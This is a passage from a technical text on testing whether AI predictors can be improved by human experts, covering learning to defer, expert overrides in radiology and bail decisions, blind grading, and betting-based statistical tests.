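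The main experiment used 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. Developers had trained the algorithms on 224,316 other images. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five radiologists served as Y, and the readings of three others served as h. Over all 500 images, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better. All eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for 148 patients, 29.6% of the total.

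The reported rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition. They also imply the following results for the radiologists.

| Reader | Had the condition when the reader said "yes" | Had the condition when the reader said "no" | Correct answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 89 of 113 (79%) | 17 of 35 (49%) | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 of 99 (78%) | 29 of 49 (59%) | 97 |
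| Radiologist 3 | 99 of 133 (74%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 107 |
| Each algorithm | 106 of 148 (72%) | – | 106 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists did better than every algorithm in this group. They measured performance by correlation with the outcome, which is zero for any algorithm that gives every patient the same answer, so a radiologist with even slight skill would have scored higher. Two of the radiologists got one more patient right than the algorithms did, and the other got nine fewer right.

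Still, the radiologists' answers were informative. Saying "yes" to all 148 patients amounts to a forecast of 100%, which has a Brier score of 0.284. Changing every forecast to 72% lowers it to 0.203 without any help from a radiologist. Using the first radiologist's answers to choose between 79% and 49% lowers it again, to 0.187. The theorem guaranteed a gain of at least 0.012 from this last step, and the actual gain was 0.016. (These figures come from the same 148 patients, so the gain on new patients would probably be a little smaller.)

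The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so private information about the patients can't explain their contribution. There are still two reasons for caution. First, the analysis used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and an algorithm that gave probabilities might have put some of these patients at 95% and others at 55%. Second, Y was itself a vote of radiologists. If radiologists share a mistaken habit, one radiologist's reading will predict the vote of five others even when all six are wrong about the patient.

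A second experiment comes closer to a test of efficiency, because it holds the algorithm's estimate roughly fixed. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether they had succeeded. The researchers used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, to build a predictor that no small decision tree could substantially improve. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best of four sets of participants. Yet among photographs with similar estimates, the guesses of all four sets helped to predict the outcome. The predictor was therefore not efficient relative to these people, even though they were not experts. But they could see the whole photograph, so the result may reflect information that the 33 features left out.

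The choice of F determines how much such a result can show. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) reanalyse the emergency-room data from the ExpertTest study. Grouping the 2,893 patients by identical inputs to the clinical score gave 669 groups of about four patients each, far too few per group to learn which patients the physicians assess well. They then took F to be all decision trees with at most three questions in a row. This gave seven groups, and the physicians' decisions still carried extra information. So a hospital could not replace the physicians' judgement with a short decision tree based on the same data, although a larger model might do better.

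### When to hand a case to the expert

A hospital may prefer to let the AI answer most cases alone and hand the rest to a doctor, rather than combine two opinions on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, a method by which a program learns which cases to hand over.

Let a be the AI's answer, and let r be 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. The system has to choose r from x before it hears from the expert. Its loss is

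E[(1 − r)·1{a ≠ Y} + r·1{h ≠ Y}],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the cases she gets. An older method, *rejection learning*, replaces the expert's mistakes with a fixed penalty for each case handed over, as if she were equally reliable on all of them.

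Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best rule is to defer when

P(h = Y | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x),

where the maximum is over the possible answers y. The right-hand side is the chance that the best possible answer from x is correct. The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high.

Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 skin lesions with the following results.

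| Lesions | Number | AI correct | Doctor correct | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 600 | 95% | 90% | AI |
| Unpigmented | 250 | 60% | 50% | AI |
| On scarred skin | 150 | 80% | 90% | Doctor |

The AI alone gets 840 cases right and the doctor alone gets 800. If the clinic defers only the lesions on scarred skin to the doctor, the combined system gets 855 right. If the clinic instead defers the unpigmented lesions, on which the AI is least reliable, the system gets 815 right, fewer than the AI alone.

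The doctor has to read 150 cases to prevent 15 mistakes. If the clinic would rather accept one more mistake than have her read ten more cases, it should not defer at all.

In this example, successful deferral also shows that the AI is not efficient relative to the doctor, because she is more accurate on scarred skin and can identify those cases beforehand.

### Training a system to defer

A program can't easily minimize the system loss directly, because small changes to the model usually leave every answer, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother training loss. The model gives a score to each possible answer and one to deferring, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive shares, q, that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

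−log q(Y) − 1{h = Y}·log q(defer).

- The first term is small when the model puts a large share on the correct answer. It is the usual loss for training a classifier.
- The second term is small when the model puts a large share on deferring. It applies only when the expert was right, so the model gets no credit for deferring to her mistakes.

Since the shares add up to 1, there is a trade-off between the two terms whenever the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's share settles at P(Y = y | x) divided by 1 + P(h = Y | x), and the share for deferring settles at P(h = Y | x) divided by the same number. Choosing the option with the largest share therefore matches the best rule. For a lesion on scarred skin, where the two answers have 80% and 20% chances of being right and the doctor has a 90% chance, the shares are 42%, 11% and 47%, so the system defers.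 For an unpigmented lesion, they are 40%, 27% and 33%, so the AI answers.

Mozannar and Sontag also include an optional weight on the first term for cases that the expert got right. A weight below 1 shifts training toward the cases that the expert got wrong, but the shares then no longer exactly follow the best rule.

A simpler approach is to train the AI model alone, estimate how reliable it and the expert are on each case, and pick the more reliable one. This can fail if the model is too simple to handle every case. Suppose the expert is perfect on a large group of cases that the model can't learn, while the model could learn a smaller group well. A model trained alone may do badly on both groups because it tries to fit both, whereas one trained with the option to defer can leave the large group to the expert and learn the smaller one.

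Joint training is a good way to build a system, but it changes the AI, so it is a poor way to test an existing one. To find out whether a particular AI has exploitable errors, testers should freeze it and train only the rule for deferring.

### Why deferral misses errors that a correction would fix

Deferral can only replace the AI's answer with the expert's, so it can leave even large predictable errors uncorrected. In the hotel example, the AI knows A, the manager knows B, and revenue differs from normal by A + B. If A is always +3 or −3 and B is always +1 or −1, which keeps their variances the same as before, the AI is off by 1 every week and the manager is off by 3. Deferring to her would make the forecast worse every week, but adding her report to the AI's would remove all the error.

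If A and B follow bell curves, as they might in a real hotel, deferral can help a little. When A is between −1 and +1, the manager's expected squared error, A², is below the AI's, which is 1. Deferring to the manager only in those weeks, about a quarter of the total, lowers the mean squared error from 1 to about 0.82, whereas correcting the AI's error still lowers it to 0.

The same weakness appears in the 148 chest X-rays. The first radiologist's answers could noticeably improve the forecasts, but handing all of these patients over to that radiologist would have added only one correct answer.

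*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with four possible diagnoses. The AI sees one yes-or-no fact, the expert sees another, and the diagnosis depends on both. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities and then has to guess, so no rule for deferring based on the AI's fact can be right more than half the time. A model that gets both facts is always right. The paper's method, *learning to ask*, therefore chooses when to consult the expert and then feeds her answer into a second model instead of adopting it as the final diagnosis.

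They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had each labelled for four conditions. When the model received only a simulated yes-or-no verdict based on these labels, asking was no better than deferring. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, asking was up to about 5% more accurate than deferring. Testers who want to know what experts can add should therefore record more than a final verdict. However, some of the gain may come from consulting several physicians instead of one.

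### Deferral with real radiologists

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings to test deferral with a frozen AI. Its main dataset has 324 chest X-rays, which up to ten radiologists had read with and without the AI's help. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the readings and treated them as one expert's.

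| System | Accuracy across 14 conditions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologists with the AI's help | 92.3% |
| AI, deferring to unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| AI, deferring to aided or unaided radiologists | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral gained nothing over the AI alone, but this doesn't show that the AI was efficient relative to the radiologists. The two were almost equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, so when they disagreed, each must have been right about half the time. If the AI was confident in those cases, people could have improved its estimates by moving them towards 50% whenever a radiologist disagreed, but a deferral rule can't do that.

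The 97.5% is much more impressive but hard to explain. The system deferred on 38% of the cases, so the radiologists must have been about 14 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those. A version that was given only the condition in question did just as well, although it could do little more than choose a reader for each of the 14 conditions. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary deferral failed because the model overfitted a small dataset, but a rule this simple has little room to overfit. If the result holds up on new images, it will show that the AI had exploitable errors relative to a panel of radiologists, though the radiologists made some of their readings after seeing the AI's output.

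Ordinary deferral did better on two larger datasets, raising accuracy from 91.0% for the AI alone to 95.0% on one, and from 94.0% for the radiologists alone to 95.3% on the other. The radiologists' readings were real, but Sun and colleagues simulated the AI by flipping correct labels more often for some conditions than for others. These gains show that the method can find a pattern that the researchers built into the AI's errors.

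Simulated experts are more common than simulated AI systems, and they cause a subtler problem. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates an expert who gives the correct label with a probability that varies over the working week, and otherwise gives the opposite label. Because the simulation generates these answers from the true labels, they contain information that no image model has, so an improvement over the AI is no evidence about real doctors. A failure to improve is also weak evidence, because the simulated mistakes fall at random across the images. A real doctor's mistakes may cluster on certain kinds of image, and a deferral rule could learn not to defer on those.

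Real annotations can also overstate experts' accuracy if the same annotations are used to set the correct answer. *DeferredSeg* (2026) studies systems that outline organs and other structures in medical images and defer difficult regions to an expert. On one dataset, the researchers used three clinicians' outlines as the experts' answers and the consensus of the same three as the correct answer. Each clinician therefore influenced the correct answer and will look better than an equally skilled outsider. On two other datasets, the researchers avoided this by using different clinicians' outlines to build the correct answer.

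## Letting experts edit or override the AI

A deferral rule chooses which cases the expert handles, but in most hospitals and courts the expert sees the AI's output on every case and decides whether to change it. Testers can save the AI's original output, let experts edit it, and score both versions on the same cases. If the edited versions score better, the experts found exploitable errors, so the AI is not efficient relative to them.

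### Which comparisons to make

If an expert changes an estimate from p to q, testers can score her edit, g = q − p, the same way as the suggested corrections described earlier. To do well, she has to notice which estimates are wrong, move them by about the right amount, and leave the others alone.

If an expert's edits make the AI's output worse, testers will want to know why. Adding a study arm in which experts judge cases without seeing the AI's output helps them find out.

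| Comparison | What it tells the testers |
|---|---|
| Expert with AI, against AI alone | Whether the expert's edits improve the AI's output |
| Expert with AI, against expert alone | Whether the AI helps the expert |
| Expert alone, against AI alone | Which of them is more accurate |
| Best statistical combination of AI and unaided expert, against AI alone | Whether the expert knows something that could improve the AI's output, even if she uses it badly |

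The AI-alone arm requires no extra work because the testers already have the saved output. Experts may remember a case they have seen, so each expert should get different cases in each arm or wait a few weeks before seeing the same case again.

Many studies only compare experts who have the AI's help with experts who don't. That comparison can help a hospital decide whether to buy the AI, but it doesn't test whether the AI is efficient. A weak doctor would do better with almost any good AI, whether or not she could correct some of its errors.

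### Twenty good overrides and thirty bad ones

Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 1,000 batches of seed will pass a germination test, and gets 900 right. Inspectors look at the sacks and override 50 predictions. Of these overrides, 20 are right and 30 are wrong, so the number of correct predictions falls to 890.

The company might conclude that its inspectors have nothing to add, but it also asked them to write down a reason for each override before the test.

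| Reason for the override | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp or mould in the sack | 22 | 16 | 6 | +10 |
| General impression | 28 | 4 | 24 | −20 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

If the company accepts only the overrides for damp or mould, it gets 910 correct predictions. The inspectors had useful information, but they also overrode the AI when they had none. The company should still check the rule on next season's batches. It could also try accepting overrides only from inspectors with good records, or learn a rule from past cases, as in the previous section.

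Even taken together, the 50 overrides were informative. The AI was wrong about 40% of the batches that the inspectors overrode and only 8% of the others. If it had given each of its predictions a 90% chance of being right, lowering this to 60% for the overridden batches would have improved its Brier score on them by 0.09. Overriding a yes-or-no answer helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time in such cases, but overrides can show that the AI is inefficient as long as it is wrong in those cases more often than its probabilities imply.

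The same thing can happen when experts edit probabilities. Suppose an expert moves every estimate by 20 percentage points and the Brier score worsens by 0.01. If the AI were efficient, the score would have worsened by 0.04, the mean squared disagreement, so her edits were in the right direction on average but too large. Applying three eighths of each edit would have improved the score by about 0.006.

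Testers should report how often experts override the AI and how often those overrides are right. For yes-or-no answers, the gain in correct answers per 100 cases is the number of overrides times (2a − 1), where a is the share of overrides that are right. An inspector who overrides one prediction in 100 and is right 90% of the time adds 0.8 correct predictions per 100. An inspector who overrides 20 in 100 and is right 52% of the time adds the same number, but this gain would become a loss if the inspector's accuracy on overrides fell below 50%.

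### The average result

When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, their changes usually make its answers worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

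| People and AI together, compared with | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

Part of the loss in the second row may come from how it was calculated. If people and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a small experiment was probably a bit lucky, and the combination's loss is measured against that score.

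The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so few could have used a modern language model. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. On open-ended creation tasks, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), but the confidence interval included zero.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. If they overrode one in five of the AI's answers, for example, 40% of their overrides must have been right, as with the seed inspectors. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself, so they must have corrected at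 least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs.

The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it. That fits the results on both tasks, but the averages can't show whether the people who made the AI's answers worse had useful information.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can separate what experts know from how well they use it. In it, 227 professional radiologists, some paid and others recruited through a hospital partner, read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

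The AI did not see the clinical histories, but the five chest specialists who set the correct answers did. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. As with the collapsed-lung study in the previous section, this scoring measures agreement with experts rather than whether the patient actually had the condition.

The researchers measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probabilities with those of radiologists who hadn't seen its output raised the score to 0.88. Recalibrating the AI couldn't have raised the AUC, which depends only on how the patients rank. The radiologists therefore had information that could improve the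 AI's estimates, although some of it came from the clinical histories.

But when the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities themselves, their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's without becoming more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's probabilities improved the radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain.

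Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

log odds with AI = d × (own log odds) + b × (evidence from the AI)

The AI's evidence is also in log odds, and ideally b and d would both be 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's estimate should multiply the odds by four. She should raise her probability to 63%, but with these weights she would raise it only to about 40%.

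In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 70%. For X-rays that look like this to her, the AI usually gives 80%, but this time it gives 40%. That is unusually low, so she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI's opinion as independent, she compares the 40% with the one-in-ten base rate, takes it as further evidence of the condition, and raises her estimate.

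The researchers estimate that this mistake would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those cases, the AI's help moved their answers about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict.

An experiment that only compared the edited answers with the AI's would have missed what the radiologists knew.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

Testers often want to study overrides that experts have already made at work, where the stakes are real. But the expert's decision may determine whether anyone learns the outcome. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

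*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. They saw details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless.

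If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can see whether that person would have misbehaved. Filling in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities shows only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court's shift system assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

1. They took all defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff, whom the algorithm would release if it used that cutoff.
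2. For each judge, they found the share of this group that she released and the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. They fitted a line across the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because the judges had similar defendants, this estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
4. They repeated this for other cutoffs and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

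Matching release rates is important because a judge may override the algorithm just to release more people, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. If so, the defendants she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release at her release rate. Their rate will be lower only if she ranks defendants by risk better than the algorithm does.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm (standard error 0.5). About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random.

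The comparison with random release is less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. These figures imply a rate of only about 9% among the defendants whom the judges detained, which seems hard to believe because it would mean that judges detained safer people than they released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and raising it by that much would put the detained group's rate at about 15%, close to the rate among those released.

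### The judges who improved on the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so it was not efficient relative to them. But the standard error was 6.1 points, so the true share could be much closer to zero. Differences between judges persisted, though. After adjusting for noise, a judge who did one point worse than another in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

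The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so the difference was in the quality of their overrides. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, which suggests that they made good use of the other details in the file. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, so the extra details seem to have made their decisions noisier. For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

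(The group of better judges was broad. It included every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of them probably did.)

A court couldn't easily identify the better judges from their backgrounds. Of the eight characteristics that the researchers checked, only a past career in law enforcement clearly predicted performance, with former police officers less likely to be in the better group. One such result in eight could easily be luck. The court would do better to use each judge's record of overrides, though most judges have too few cases for a precise estimate. (A later section discusses which experts to compare an AI with.)

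### Decisions that change the outcome

An expert's decision can also change the outcome she is predicting. In the emergency-room study, this may have favoured the physicians, but it can also favour the AI. Suppose an AI gives a patient a 10% chance of a relapse, and the doctor thinks the risk is much higher. She prescribes a stronger drug, and the patient stays well. The AI's estimate then looks right, even if the doctor was right about what would have happened without the drug.

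This could also explain some of the better judges' success. They were much more likely than other judges to require treatment for drug abuse or counselling for mental health problems. If these conditions prevented misconduct, the judges would appear better at predicting it.

Where the stakes allow it, testers can toss a coin to choose whose decision to carry out whenever the expert and the AI disagree. Suppose doctors override an AI's treatment choice for 100 patients out of 1,000. If 40 of the 50 patients who get the doctor's choice recover, against 35 of the 50 who get the AI's, the overrides raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the disputed cases, or one point over all patients, though with so few patients this difference could be luck. The coin toss also prevents selective labels from biasing the comparison, provided the testers can measure recovery under either decision.

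This shows which decision works better, but not necessarily who predicted better. A court that counted only misconduct would favour detaining everyone, since people in jail can't miss a court date. Testers have to count the harm of detention too, or hold the release rate fixed, as Angelova and colleagues did.

### Edits for reasons other than accuracy

Experts sometimes change an AI's output for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A doctor may admit a patient because she fears a lawsuit, or an editor may rewrite a correct sentence to suit the house style. If testers score only accuracy, these changes will look like mistakes or not affect the score.

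In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, so different priorities among these probably don't explain why most judges did badly.

Still, judges respond to other pressures. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A test run in the month before an election would have found far fewer overrides, although the judges presumably knew as much as before.

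A recommendation can also change how risky a decision is for the person making it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that recommendations make some decisions less risky for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

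Testers can reduce this problem by asking experts to edit the AI's probability separately from its recommendation. A doctor who agrees that a patient has an 8% risk but wants to admit him anyway will then change only the recommendation. Paying experts for accuracy, as in the direction test, also helps.

### Experts who anchor on the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An expert who would have said 60% on her own may say 75% after seeing an AI's 80%, even if her evidence deserves more weight.

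Moderate anchoring does little harm when experts edit probabilities. An expert who moves only half as far as the best edit still gets 75% of the possible improvement. With yes-or-no answers, she may get none of it, because a doubt too weak to change the answer has no effect. An expert who sees a plausible answer first may also stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

Testers can ask experts for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered a question, saw a language model's answer and the documents it cited, then kept or changed their own answer. As the title indicates, the model's help made them more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. With both answers on record, testers can count how often physicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after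 seeing the AI's, and how often they did the reverse.

But people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to, so this order can make them override the AI too often. Testers can check for this by showing half the experts the AI's answer first. Some of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment read the same X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Their answers moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session, so the gap seems to have been long enough to prevent earlier sessions from influencing later answers.

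Experts' past experience with an AI also affects how often they override it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the AI failed on made no clear difference.

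In an override experiment, an expert who happens to see the AI fail several times during practice might reject more of its answers, including correct ones. Testers should give every expert the same practice cases, with the AI making errors about as often as it does in the real cases.

### Current language models

Recent experiments with language models mostly measure whether the AI helps doctors. The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomized study from April 2026 with 101 physicians and GPT-5.4. Each physician handled six cases, two under each of three conditions:

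- internet search and medical references, but no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resources they liked, including commercial medical AI.

This gave 606 responses, 202 per condition. Every physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians should largely cancel out. The main analysis counted each response under its assigned condition, even if the physician ignored the chat window. It therefore measures the benefit of having access to GPT-5.4, which may be smaller than the benefit of using it.

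The study also compared physicians with language models working alone, but it is not a full override experiment. Physicians who chat with a model ask different questions and get different answers, so there is no single original answer to compare with their final responses. To test whether physicians can correct GPT-5.4, the researchers could save one of its treatment plans for each case, have physicians edit the plan, and score both versions.

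In a smaller study, nine primary care physicians revised their own plans after seeing an AI's recommendations. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that this raised their adherence to medical guidelines to 70.0% and led to very few harmful changes. One physician accepted some of the AI's suggestions but rejected its advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. In that case the expert caught the AI's error, but the 70.0% doesn't show whether physicians improved on the AI's advice overall. To find out, testers would need to score the AI's recommendations on the same cases.

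### Grading reports and code

Treatment plans, research reports and computer programs have no single number to compare with an outcome. Letting experts edit them tests something closer to instrumental efficiency, because the experts are trying to improve the product instead of predicting the direction of an error. Testers can still compare the original and edited versions with *blind grading*.

1. They save the AI's draft and have an expert edit a copy.
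2. They remove anything that reveals which version is which, such as tracked changes and comments.
3. They show both versions in random order to graders who took no part in the editing.
4. The graders choose the better version or mark the errors in each, and the testers average their verdicts.

Blinding stops graders from favouring a version because a person or an AI wrote it, but it doesn't help them recognize mistakes, which can be difficult. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians graded records of patient visits to see whether a tool called AI Consult reduced clinical errors. Their agreement on whether a record contained an error was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

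If graders make random mistakes, they will underestimate the difference between the versions. Suppose the edited version is better in 80% of pairs, but graders identify the better version only 60% of the time. They will then prefer the edited version in only 56% of pairs. More graders can average out these mistakes.

Mistakes that graders share are worse, because adding graders won't remove them. Suppose an expert deletes a confident paragraph from a report because she knows it is false. Graders who don't know this may prefer the original because it seems more thorough. The test would then count a good edit as bad, and the AI would look harder to improve than it is. This is most likely when the editor knows more than the graders, which is also when her edits may be most valuable.

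Using a language model as the grader doesn't solve this problem. In the AI Consult study, GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, but the models' ratings tended to show a larger benefit from the tool. It reduced treatment errors by 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings, 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's and 19.1% according to o3's. The models may have detected real improvements that the physicians missed, or they may have been biased towards the kind of advice that language models give. Agreement with physicians can't show which, since the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

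Where possible, it is better to check an expert's edits against something other than a grader's opinion. Testers can run the original and edited code on the same hidden tests, or look up each factual claim that an expert changed in a report. They can score medical plans against published guidelines, although this penalizes a doctor who has a good reason to depart from them. If only graders can judge the output, testers can put known errors into some drafts and measure how many the graders catch.

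## Betting against the AI

Experts can bet against an AI instead of editing its output. As in the flight example, the testers treat each estimate as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. An expert buys when she thinks the estimate is too low and sells when she thinks it is too high. If her winnings grow beyond what luck could explain, the AI is not efficient relative to her.

Testers can check the results as they arrive and stop at any time without invalidating the statistics. If an AI's estimates contradict each other, a bettor can guarantee a profit years before anyone learns the outcomes.

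### The rules

The expert starts with some capital, K₀, in real or play money. Before each outcome, she sees the AI's price, p_t, and chooses a number λ_t. Her capital then becomes

K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + λ_t(Y_t − p_t)).

Here λ_t is the number of tickets she buys per dollar of capital. It is negative if she sells and zero if she has no view. She can't lose more than she has, so the bracket must not fall below zero whether the event happens or not. That gives the limits

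−1/(1 − p_t) ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/p_t.

At a price of 70 cents, λ can be anything from −3.33 to 1.43, and at either limit she risks all her money.

Suppose an AI forecasts whether a ferry will sail, and a harbour master with $100 bets against it three times.

| AI's price | λ | Her bet | Did the ferry sail? | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | +0.5 | Buys 50 tickets | Yes | $115.00 |
| 40 cents | −0.5 | Sells 57.5 tickets | No | $138.00 |
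| 80 cents | +0.5 | Buys 69 tickets | No | $82.80 |

She won two bets out of three but lost money overall, because on the last one she risked 80 cents a ticket to win 20.

### Why 20 times the stake is convincing

If the AI's prices are right given everything the harbour master knows, Y_t − p_t averages zero whatever λ_t she chooses. No betting strategy then changes her expected capital, including raising her stakes after a win, doubling them after a loss or sitting out for a month. The zero average is the efficiency condition from earlier, with λ in place of the correction g.

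Her capital can still grow by luck, but rarely by much. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $2,000, 20 times her starting capital. Her final capital still averages $100, and it is never negative. If she reached $2,000 more than one time in 20, those successes alone would push the average above $100. So her chance of ever reaching $2,000 is at most 5%.

If the prices are right, the chance that a bettor ever multiplies her starting capital by 1/α is at most α. Jean Ville published this result, now called *Ville's inequality*, in 1939. Testers can therefore reject the hypothesis that the prices are right, at the 5% level, as soon as her capital reaches 20 times its starting value. The rejection stands even if she would have lost everything the next day.

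An ordinary significance test isn't valid if testers decide when to stop based on the results so far. If they recompute the p-value after every case and stop the first time it falls below 5%, they will eventually get a "significant" result even if the AI's prices are perfect.

Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, recommends replacing p-values with betting in most statistical work. He imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast the rain or the temperature. The forecasts follow no fixed sampling plan, but a sceptic who turns $1 into $1,000 by betting against them over a year or two has convincing evidence that the forecaster is poor at his job. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

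Shafer suggests converting a p-value into a betting score with the formula 1/√p − 1, which turns 0.05 into 3.5. A score of 20 would need a p-value of about 0.002, so by this standard it is much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05. Shafer chose the formula only because it is easy to remember, and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland objects that it seems to have no justification. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, also asks for real examples in which the choice of betting score follows from the goals of the study. Testing an AI seems to be a good candidate, because the AI sets the prices, the bettor is the person whose knowledge is in question, and nobody has to convert a p-value.

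An expert who loses money betting against the AI proves much less than one who makes money. Shafer points out that a low score may only mean that someone should try a different bet next time.

### Two ways to get a false alarm

Testers should multiply the results of bets only if the bets settle one after another. Suppose the AI gives each of ten ferries a 70% chance of sailing tomorrow, and all ten will sail unless a storm stops them all. The harbour master sets λ = −1 for each. If the testers multiply the ten results, a storm turns her $1 into $1.7¹⁰, or about $200, even if the AI was exactly right that such storms come on 30% of days.

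For bets that are open at the same time, testers should add the terms λ(Y − p) inside a single bracket whose total cannot fall below zero. With λ = −0.1 for each ferry, the storm multiplies her capital by 1.7 instead of 200.

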